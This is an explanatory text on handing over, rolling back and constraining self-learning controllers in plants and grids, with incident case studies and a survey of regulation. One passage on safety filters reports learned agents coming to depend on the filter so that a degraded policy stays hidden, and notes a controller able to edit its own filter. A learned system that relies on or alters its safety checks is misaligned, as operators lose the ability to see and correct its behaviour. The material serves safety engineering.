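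### Handing over a running plant

Operators often have to change controllers while the plant is running, and the change can itself disturb it. The heated tank from earlier follows next y = 0.9y + 0.2u, and holding it at 10 degrees above its surroundings takes a power of 5. Suppose a learned controller is holding it there when engineers switch to an older controller that computes

u = 2e + I

where e is the target minus the temperature, and I grows each minute by half the error. This I is the integral term of a PID controller. When the temperature is on target, e is zero and I supplies the whole output.

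If the older controller last ran when the tank needed a power of 2, its saved I is 2. At the switch, the power drops from 5 to 2, and the tank cools by about 0.9 degrees over three minutes before it starts to recover. Both controllers work properly, and only the switch between them causes the disturbance.

Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer. Just before the switch, they set I to the present power minus 2e, so that the new controller's first output equals the old one's last. In this example, I is set to 5, and the temperature doesn't change.

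A controller that keeps calculating on standby can cause a bigger disturbance. Suppose the learned controller holds the tank at 9.5 degrees to save energy, while the standby's target is still 10. The standby measures an error of 0.5 and adds 0.25 to I every minute, although its output isn't connected to anything. After an hour, I has risen from 5 to 20, which is called integrator wind-up. When the standby takes over, its output is more than 21, so the heater runs at its maximum, say 8. I starts to fall only once the tank is above 10 degrees, so the temperature climbs to about 13.2 degrees before it starts to drop. Continually resetting I on standby to match the power the heater is actually delivering prevents this.

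A PID controller stores a running total of past error, and engineers know what that number means. A neural network with an internal memory may store hundreds of numbers, and no simple formula gives their correct values when an earlier version is restored. Engineers can let the restored network process recent readings before they connect it, but those readings show how the plant responded to a different controller.

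### Two stable controllers that fail together

Even when each handover is smooth, repeated switching can be dangerous. Operators who trust neither version may switch back and forth between them, and an automatic fallback can switch many times a second. In the 1990s the control theorist Michael Branicky published an example in which switching between two stable controllers makes the plant unstable.

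Let x and y be two deviations from target, such as pressure and flow in suitable units, with time in seconds. Under controller P,

dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y

and under controller Q,

dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −10x − y

The matrices are [−1 10; −100 −1] for P and [−1 100; −10 −1] for Q. Both have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The −1 means deviations shrink by about 63 per cent a second, and the 31.6 means they oscillate about five times a second. Either controller alone brings the plant to its target.

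On a graph with x across and y up, both controllers move the plant clockwise around the target in narrow, slowly shrinking ellipses, which are tall under P and wide under Q. In a quarter-turn, P converts a deviation of 1 in x into one of about 3 in y, and in the next quarter-turn back into slightly less than 1 in x. Over the same two quarter-turns, Q converts a deviation of 1 in y into one of about 3 in x, then back into slightly less than 1 in y.

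Now suppose that P is in charge whenever x and y have opposite signs (quadrants 2 and 4 of the graph) and Q whenever they have the same sign (quadrants 1 and 3). Each controller then acts only during the quarter-turns in which it enlarges the deviation. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the plant moves like this:

| Quadrant | Controller in charge | Deviation at the end of the quadrant |
|---|---|---|
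| 4 | P | y = −3.0 |
| 3 | Q | x = −9.1 |
| 2 | P | y = 27 |
| 1 | Q | x = 82 |

The deviation roughly triples in each quadrant, and a full turn takes a fifth of a second. If the controllers exchange quadrants, the deviation shrinks to about 30 per cent of its previous size in each one. The same two controllers, switching equally often, can therefore stabilise the plant or destroy it, depending on when they switch.

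After a single switch, the deviation can grow to about three times its size, but it then dies away because one controller stays in charge. After 1.2 seconds it is smaller than it was at the switch, so this pair is stable as long as the operators always wait at least that long before switching again. Engineers call this minimum wait a dwell time. They have to work it out for each pair of versions, and it can change if one of the pair is still learning.

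### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

Four cases from working infrastructure show what undoing a change can involve. None was caused by a self-modifying controller, but a change to one could spread in similar ways.

The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use. From about 2005, German rules told solar systems on local networks to disconnect at once if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This made sense while solar power was scarce, because a few systems switching off would help correct a surplus. Manufacturers built the setting into the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid, so each sale added another system that would disconnect at 50.2 hertz.

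By 2011 the systems set to shut down at 50.2 hertz could produce several times the roughly 3 gigawatts that continental Europe keeps in fast reserve for sudden losses. If the frequency had reached that level on a sunny day, they would all have shut down at once, turning a small surplus into a dangerous shortage. The danger took about five years to become widely recognised. Engineers found it by analysis, before it had caused a blackout.

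Changing the rule fixed only new systems. Under Germany's System Stability Ordinance of July 2012, network operators had to arrange changes to around 315,000 existing systems of more than 10 kilowatts, with deadlines running to the end of 2014. Electricity customers paid for electricians to visit the systems and alter their settings or software so that they would no longer all disconnect at the same frequency.

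No inverter had malfunctioned, and the designers had no earlier version to restore. The setting had become dangerous because so many systems used it.

### The Nest thermostats of January 2016

In December 2015, Nest sent its thermostats a software update with a bug that could drain the battery. In January, some thermostats shut down and left homes without heating. Nest co-founder Matt Rogers told Nick Bilton of the *New York Times* that the bug had not shown up for about two weeks. Nest did not disclose how long its engineers then took to find it. The bug was in ordinary software, not in the schedule that the thermostat learns.

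A thermostat with a flat battery can't download a repair. Some owners had to follow a nine-step procedure that included taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it through a USB cable, putting it back and restarting it. Nest said it had solved the problem for 99.5 per cent of customers, which would still leave 5,000 cold homes for every million customers. Owners who were away in January could not do this, and might have come home to frozen pipes.

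### Cloudflare's alternating files

Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic and screens it for attacks. One of its tools, a machine-learning model, scores how likely a request is to come from a program rather than a person. A configuration file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

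Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. The query that builds the model's feature file then began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200 in the software that handles web traffic, and that software crashed when it read the file. Customers' websites began to fail at 11:28, although the model itself had not changed.

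Engineers took just over two hours to diagnose the problem. Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part produced it. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, also went down. The engineers weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37.

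At 14:24 engineers stopped the program that automatically produced new files. They then inserted an old file by hand and forced the core software to restart, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. If they had restored the old file without stopping the program, a new bad file could have replaced it within five minutes. Rolling back a controller that is still learning would fail in the same way, because its new updates would change the restored version.

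Customers trying to log in again overloaded the control panel until about 15:30, and the last services did not return until 17:06. Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no errors, but the software gave every request a score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors. The fault still affected the older version, where it was less damaging but harder to notice.

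### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November 2026, after radio and radar signals became unreliable. Hindustan Times' *L3Harris, contractor that revamped Trump’s Qatar-gifted jet, questioned by Sean Duffy* quotes Bedford as saying he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the maker of the SMART planning tool also denied any link.

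The trouble started at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a router as part of replacing a copper line with optical fibre. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that when a technician activated the new router, one in Amarillo, Texas, that had been in place for about three weeks also began to flood the network with messages. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made the older equipment unstable. The instability reached 17 of the 22 en route centres.

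The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. An FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado only hours later, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded in its review that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by detecting it late.

L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado and Amarillo sites. The FAA also switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. But restoring the network did not return aircraft, crews and passengers to where they should have been. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days. A permanent return to the old arrangement was not possible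 either, because the copper line was due to be discontinued.

The cause is still in dispute. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the technician had already tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned in November, he did not know that the fibre line had a fault, and the fault kept the router from configuring itself properly. He "forced it through", Bedford said, and the messages cascaded over a backup copper line. His account comes from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

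Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and put it in the wrong place. Cisco also faulted the placement in its review, because a router with that broadcasting function belongs near the centre of a network, not at its edge. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, said the device had worked as the installer configured it. These accounts largely agree on what happened and differ mainly on who should have prevented it. Bedford described a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

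The logs could narrow this down, but access to them is disputed too. Duffy told senators on 2 December that the government couldn't get the logs because L3Harris owned them. L3Harris said that it had given full access and that FAA officials began reading them at its headquarters on 14 November, as MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. Both accounts could be true if officials could read the logs there but not take copies. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. An operator could face a similar dispute if its vendor holds the only record of a learning controller's updates.

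### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, the operator installs a new version on a few units, waits, and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. A rollback then involves far fewer units. If a fault affects one home in 1,000, a first stage of 3,000 homes has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected home.

The operator also has to wait long enough at each stage for bugs to appear. Nest's bug took about two weeks to appear, so a three-day stage would probably have missed it. A four-stage release with a two-week wait after each of the first three stages would have had a good chance of catching it, but the last homes would then get every update, including security fixes, six weeks late.

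Cloudflare already released software in stages, but sent configuration changes to the whole network almost at once. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, another such change disrupted 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The company then decided to treat configuration changes like software, with checks at each stage and automatic rollback (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare reported in 2026 that the full programme of repairs, which also included new emergency procedures, took more than two quarters to finish. Staging also delays new defences, so each minute spent checking a file of bot features gives attackers another minute against the old ones.

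Staged release works badly when a fault depends on how many units share a setting. An early stage of Germany's solar programme would not have revealed the problem with the 50.2 hertz rule, because a few thousand inverters could not disturb the grid. The FAA was also, in effect, installing its new routers in stages. L3Harris had told lawmakers that 69 of more than 3,600 planned routers were operational, and officials said that at least 68 earlier installations had caused no trouble. Having so few routers made it quick to switch off the broadcasting function, but it did not limit the damage, because they all shared one network. Each stage needs a boundary that a fault cannot cross, such as a separate section of the network, and building those boundaries costs money.

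Procedures must also cover small jobs. In May, L3Harris (2026) described a method of testing new equipment alongside the old, then switching over at quiet times with full backups. But the FAA said after the ground stop that work at remote sites typically took place during the day, and the November trouble began on a Friday afternoon. It is unclear whether L3Harris's method was meant for a single router at a radio site. The FAA had adopted safeguards for design changes after the 2009 failure, but Bedford told Congress he did not think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

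### Saving matched versions

A saved version of a learning controller has to include the parameters, optimiser state, stored experience, scaling figures and settings, all saved at the same moment and under one label, along with the version of the software that reads them. This takes little storage. The million-parameter network described earlier takes up 4 megabytes, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, raises that to 12 by keeping two extra numbers for each parameter. A store of 100,000 records with 100 readings each would add about 40 megabytes.

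Most of the cost comes from keeping the old versions usable. Someone has to restore one on test equipment from time to time, repair its security holes and check that it still works with current meters and databases. The test should start from the plant's present condition, for example with empty batteries or 750 app users, since the version has already passed under the old conditions. It should also cover the order of events during recovery, because removing a faulty part may not restore everything at once. In the 2009 failure, a technician removed the faulty router card at 13:59 GMT. eWEEK's timeline shows 13 smaller sites reporting a loss of service at 14:17 and the last sites returning at 15:30.

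In homes, saved versions also raise a privacy problem. A heating controller's stored experience shows when people sleep and go out, so a manufacturer that keeps a year of backups also has a year of these records.

### Practising manual operation

Staff can run a plant by hand in an emergency only if they still know how and the manual controls still work. In December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them, so crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The companies were then able to run parts of their networks without normal automation for months.

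Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice in a simulator where that was impractical. If a learned controller cuts a plant's energy use by 10 per cent, running the plant by hand for one day in 30 gives up about 3 per cent of that saving. Staff time costs more than the lost saving, and every manual session carries some risk of a mistake. Simulators avoid that risk but are expensive and need updating whenever the plant changes. Casner's results suggest that operators should practise diagnosing faults as well as working the switches.

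A home has no trained operator, so a manufacturer can instead fit a simple switch that runs the boiler without the thermostat's software, at a small extra cost per unit. Such a switch would have let Nest's customers heat their homes while they waited for a repair.

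## Technical limits on what a learning controller may do

Engineers can build protection into the control loop, so that safety does not depend on someone being at home to bypass a faulty thermostat with a manual switch. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the learned controller proposes and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones. Unlike leakage and projection, which repair self-tuning controllers by limiting their parameters, a safety filter limits the controller's actions, so it can work even when nobody knows what the parameters mean. The controller can keep learning while the filter is in place.

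### A trusted controller in reserve

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, credits to Sha (2001). A learned controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback controller if the plant gets too close to the edge of its safe range.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still help. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour. When the car is two feet away, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

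Suppose a driverless train is travelling at 20 metres a second towards the end of its track, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second. It needs 200 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half-second, and with 215 metres left the learned controller proposes to speed up by 1 metre a second every second. Half a second later the train would have about 205 metres left and need 210 to stop, so the monitor applies the brakes. If the controller had proposed to hold its speed, the train would still have needed 200 metres to stop with 205 left, and the monitor would have let it continue.

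This monitor uses a formula that engineers worked out beforehand. A complicated plant may have no such formula, so the monitor instead simulates the fallback at every step to check whether it would still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run.

Their main example from real service involves a human pilot rather than a learned controller. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

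Some learned controllers in industry also work within older limits. Google's local control system checked each cooling action again, and the Fadhili gas plant kept its safety interlocks. The published figures from Fadhili don't show how often the interlocks acted.

Later versions of Simplex relax its original rules. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control for good once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Their design hands control back to the learned controller and retrains it during operation, which brings back the risks of repeated switching. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses a fallback that nobody has verified beforehand. Instead, the system checks the fallback's plans during operation, and if the latest plan fails, it can follow the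 last one that passed.

### Shields computed in advance

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a formal model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts with a coarse model of the system being controlled and rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen over time. The program treats the model and rules as a game in which the surroundings make the worst move the model permits and the controller replies. It finds every state from which the surroundings could force a breach of the rules, and the shield blocks actions that could lead to those states.

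Suppose a building's roof tank must never hold less than 100 litres. Residents use at most 200 litres a minute. The pump delivers more than that, but once it stops it must stay off for three minutes. Residents could use 600 litres in that time, so the shield prevents the controller from stopping the pump when the tank holds less than 700. Above that level the controller chooses freely, so it can learn when electricity is cheap without running the tank dry.

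The shield can remove "stop the pump" from the list of available actions, or let the controller choose and then correct the choice. The computation needed to build the shield depends on the rules and the coarse model, not on the size of the controller's neural network. The model must be pessimistic enough to cover events such as a burst pipe. If the burst drains 300 litres a minute, a tank that held 700 litres when the pump stopped will be empty before the pump can restart.

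### Barrier functions

For quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or line loading, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the plant is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. At the limit itself h is zero, so it may not fall any further.

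Take a room with an upper limit of 24 °C. It is 5 °C outside, time is in hours, and u is the heating in degrees an hour:

dT/dt = u − 0.2(T − 5)

Here h = 24 − T, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.2(T − 5) + α(24 − T)

The first term covers the heat the room is losing. The second is an allowance for warming up, which falls to zero at 24 °C.

| Room temperature | Heat loss, degrees an hour | Most heating allowed with α = 1 |
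|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 22 °C | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 23 °C | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 24 °C | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Suppose the learned policy has drifted and now constantly commands 10 degrees an hour of heating. Without the filter, a room at 20 °C would pass 24 °C after about 36 minutes and keep warming towards 55 °C. With the filter, the four-degree gap to 24 °C shrinks to about 1.5 degrees after an hour and 0.5 after two, but never closes. If α were 5, the filter would not change the same command until the room reached 22.7 °C, and would then cut the heating more sharply.

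When there are several actions and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this gives smoother corrections than Simplex, where switching between two controllers can wear out equipment.

### Limits on an average

Constrained reinforcement learning trains the policy itself to respect a limit. Each step produces a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 whenever a power line is overloaded and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard problem as

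maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where d is the most cost the designers will accept. A common method subtracts λc from the reward. It raises the multiplier λ while the expected cost is above d and lowers it while there is room to spare. The penalty therefore grows in response to breaches, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a live grid.

A policy that meets the limit can still exceed it badly at times, because the limit applies to an expected total. For example, if a line may be overloaded in 1 per cent of five-minute steps over a year, the limit permits about 88 hours of overload, which could all come in one stretch of more than three and a half days.

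The average also covers different choices of policy. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 at no cost, another earns 20 at a cost of 4, and the limit on average cost is 1. The best mixture picks the second policy at random a quarter of the time and earns 12.5 on average. Its average cost is exactly 1, but whenever it picks the second policy, the cost is four times the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues confirm that the best solution to a constrained problem may have to be random in this way. They describe limits that must hold at every step as hard to learn, and say that designers often leave them to an external safety filter.

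*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) tested constrained learning for correcting mismatches between electricity supply and demand, using 3,840 dispatch decisions from eight days that were not in the training data. The remaining constraint cost averaged about 0.002 in the grid's normalised units, which is small but could reflect either many tiny breaches or a few serious ones. The paper also found that methods which build up λ from past breaches are brittle and need extensive tuning.

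### Safety filters on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) tested a shield on Grid2Op, the simulator that Dogoulis and Cordy also used. In the full two-level system, a learned policy proposes a change to the network, and the shield simulates the result one step ahead. If the shield predicts that any line would carry more than 98 per cent of its capacity, it blocks the change and the system takes no action.

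Malik trained the policies on a grid with 14 substations, then tested them on the same grid with a line forced out of service and on a larger grid not used in training. A loading of 1 means a line is at full capacity.

| Grid | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with an outage | Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
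| Small, with an outage | Ordinary policy and shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small, with an outage | Two-level policy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large, unseen | Ordinary policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large, unseen | Ordinary policy and shield | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large, unseen | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large, unseen | Two-level policy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

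On the small grid, the shield made the ordinary policy last three times as long, but lines still went well over capacity. Losing one line can overload another without any action by the controller, and doing nothing doesn't relieve the overload. The two-level system did much better, but little of that was due to the shield, which blocked five actions in 20 runs and so never intervened in at least 15 of them.

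The test on the large, unseen grid is weak evidence about the shield, because every controller survived to the end, including the ordinary policy without a shield. That policy had lasted only 164 steps on the grid it was trained on, even with no outage, so the large grid was probably an easier test. The preprint is also unfinished in places. It still contains a note to insert the charts, and it describes the large grid as having 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses (connection points) in another, which is inconsistent because connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

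Malik's shield predicted the effect of each action with the same simulator that then ran the grid, which is another advantage a real shield would lack. Malik acknowledges that real use would need fast approximations, and that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that build up slowly.

Dogoulis and Cordy added a risk network to their controller. This is a softer limit, because nothing blocks a dangerous action that the network wrongly rates as safe. The network raised average survival from 1,679 steps to the full 2,017 on the grid with 14 substations, and from 1,391 to 1,774 on one with 36.

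Simulating every candidate action before choosing one earned slightly more reward on the 36-substation grid than the risk network did, but took 184 milliseconds a step instead of about one. Each step lasts five minutes, so an operator of a grid that size would have time for the full check. All these tests used the grids from training, so neither study shows that a filter also protects an unfamiliar grid.

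### What the guarantee depends on

The barrier condition keeps the room below 24 °C for any policy, but only if the filter's assumptions hold. If the heater is 20 per cent stronger than in the filter's model, the room settles at 24.7 °C with α = 1 and the same drifted policy. If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C, the filter allows the heater to add 7 degrees an hour indefinitely, and the room warms towards 40 °C.

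The filter also works only if a safe action exists. If strong sunshine adds 5 degrees an hour, the room will warm towards 30 °C even with the heater off, and the filter can do nothing more. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists this among the open problems of barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the plant safe but leaves it stuck. According to the review, the main obstacle to wider use is handling systems that have many variables, or some that the controller can't observe. A regional grid has many variables, and its controller can't observe all of them.

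Other controllers can break the guarantee too. Suppose two car chargers share a transformer with 10 kilowatts to spare, and each has a filter that lets it take up to 60 per cent of the remaining capacity at each step. One charger alone could take 6 kilowatts, then 2.4, and so on without ever reaching the limit. If both act at once, they could take 12 kilowatts and overload the transformer. Each filter prevents an overload if the other load stays constant. Like the two route-guidance apps, the chargers need a single limit divided between them.

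Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the plant runs. Hobbs and colleagues suggest watching for components that stop sending their regular signal and for readings outside a reasonable range. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C would pass both checks, so the filter needs a second thermometer to compare it with.

The second device should preferably have a different design. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such faults are common in learned components. A fallback that shares the learned controller's sensors and software may therefore fail with it.

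### When the filter hides a failing policy

A safety filter that works well can hide how bad the policy behind it has become. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, most of them with a safety filter, on simulated tasks and tested them with the filter on and off. In one set of spacecraft-docking runs, the agents had learned to rely on the filter, succeeding 92 per cent of the time with it on and 34 per cent with it off.

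Agents only sometimes came to depend on the filter. Those that balanced a pendulum did equally well without it, and in otherwise identical set-ups the random seed could determine whether agents became dependent. Dependence was less likely when agents lost reward each time the filter intervened. With that penalty, agents in a three-dimensional version of the docking task succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with or without the filter.

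A safety override can end up controlling the system most of the time. In one variant of a pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the override acted on 80.6 per cent of steps. Someone who saw only that the pendulum was upright could easily have credited the learned policy with keeping it there.

An imperfect safety filter is a greater risk when the controller keeps learning in service, because its policy can deteriorate. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand. If the policy makes ten such proposals a year, one gets through every century on average. If the policy deteriorates until it makes 10,000 a year, ten get through every year. The plant's record looks perfect until the first unsafe proposal gets through.

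Operators would see the change much sooner in the filter's log, because interventions would have risen a thousandfold. They can set an alarm on the number of interventions. They can also run a copy of the current policy in a simulator with the filter off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, and withdraw the policy if it has come to depend on the filter.

### Easier to audit, at a price

Despite these weaknesses, a filter is far easier to check than the policy it limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts remains out of reach, and recommends enforcing limits during operation as a practical complement. The room's filter is a single line of arithmetic, and its proof covers every policy, so it remains valid however often the policy changes. Hobbs and colleagues argue that, with filters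 in general, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes.

The strongest argument for a filter on a self-modifying controller is that an auditor can check the limits once and then concentrate on whether the assumptions about the plant, the sensors and the neighbouring controllers still hold. The argument fails if the controller can edit the filter, so the filter should run where the controller has no permission to change it.

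Hobbs and colleagues also say that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. One reason is that a filter enforces only the limits someone wrote down. The room's filter would let a drifting policy waste energy by holding an empty room at 23.9 °C all night.

A safety margin reduces performance. To keep the room below 24 °C even if the heater is 20 per cent stronger than expected, the filter has to allow about a sixth less heating. If the heater is only as strong as expected, the room can then get no warmer than 23.3 °C. On a power line, a similar margin is capacity that the operator has paid for and can't use.

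Training a policy with its filter can recover some of the loss. *FAITH* (2026) found that a policy achieved less if it had trained without its filter, because it had not adapted to the corrections. But Hamilton's agents came to depend on the filter by training with it, so engineers who train a policy this way still need to test it without the filter.

Operators also have to tolerate the interventions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery by the F-16 system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, and they wanted the system to step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

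## How laws and standards treat systems that keep learning

A safety filter lets an auditor check a controller's limits once, but most approval procedures apply to the controller itself. Engineers test a particular version, an assessor reviews the results, and the approval covers that version. A controller that updates itself every five minutes goes through 288 versions a day, and none lasts long enough to build a useful test record.

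Regulators can refuse to approve controllers that learn in service, approve a range of changes in advance, or require a new assessment after each substantial change. Aviation regulators have so far approved only models that do not learn in service. The US Food and Drug Administration approves ranges of changes in advance, and the EU's AI Act combines advance approval with reassessment.

### Aviation approves one version at a time

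The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, separates "learned" AI, which is a frozen model, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during operation.

The maker of a learned system has to show that it is safe in all the conditions it is likely to meet in service. The maker may record data in flight, retrain the model and release a new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often updates can come. Some aircraft already use machine learning in this form. The developers of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions, used machine learning to build its risk models, and its logic stays fixed in flight.

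The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a system that keeps learning, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. It treats this as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for instance to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would leave the updates between checks unexamined. Manufacturers have no established way to get a learning system approved, although the FAA has not banned such systems outright.

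The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems used in flight. It excludes AI that makes more efficient use of airspace, so it would not settle how the FAA should assess a planning tool such as SMART.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been cautious even about frozen models. Its first guidance, in 2021, covered only models frozen when approved. In March 2024 it said it would initially accept no machine learning at its highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It would accept models trained without labelled examples only where a failure would have minor effects.

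In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so covering this method does not amount to accepting learning in service. EASA's public summaries of the draft do not mention learning in service. However, a paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026) lists data drift and performance degradation among the issues regulators should ask about after a system enters service.

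Binding European rules for AI in aviation are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning will follow, and a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

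### Keeping learning out of the safety function

Factories and power stations rely on functional-safety standards, of which IEC 61508 is the most general. It applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each function has a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows an average of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 at most one in 100 million hours.

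The 2010 edition rates techniques for designing safety software at each level. It marks two techniques, using AI to correct faults and letting software reconfigure itself during operation, as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A developer can still use either technique, but has to justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor. The entries predate modern neural networks, so they are a poor guide to assessing a learned policy. When engineers change a safety function, they must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests, which is impractical if a controller updates itself every five minutes.

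A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers whether the AI performs a safety function, could affect one indirectly, or is separated well enough to have no effect on one. The report sets no requirements, but a further series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. In December 2025, CISA and its partners warned that international AI standards were still designed mainly for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of operational technology (OT).

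Engineers can let the learning controller run the process and give the safety function to separate equipment that doesn't learn. The Fadhili gas plant did this by keeping its existing interlocks. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, encourages this separation by limiting the risk reduction engineers can claim for the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, however well it performs.

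The learning itself remains largely unregulated, and drift in the controller's behaviour can still undermine the safety case. IEC 61508 rates a protective system differently if it has to act more than once a year. Suppose engineers rated a shutdown system assuming it would act once every five years. If the controller drifts until it triggers a shutdown every month, the shutdown system is working outside the conditions its rating covers, even though nobody has modified it. Plant owners can detect this by counting shutdowns and comparing their frequency with the rate assumed in the safety file.

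### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medicine has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medical devices, explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 explains what a plan for AI software should contain.

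- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

Suppose a program flags irregular heartbeats and the plan lets its maker retrain it on recordings from new hospitals. The protocol might require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the irregular rhythms in a set of recordings that the maker never uses for training. A version that meets this requirement can be released without a fresh review. If the maker wants the program to diagnose a different disease, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

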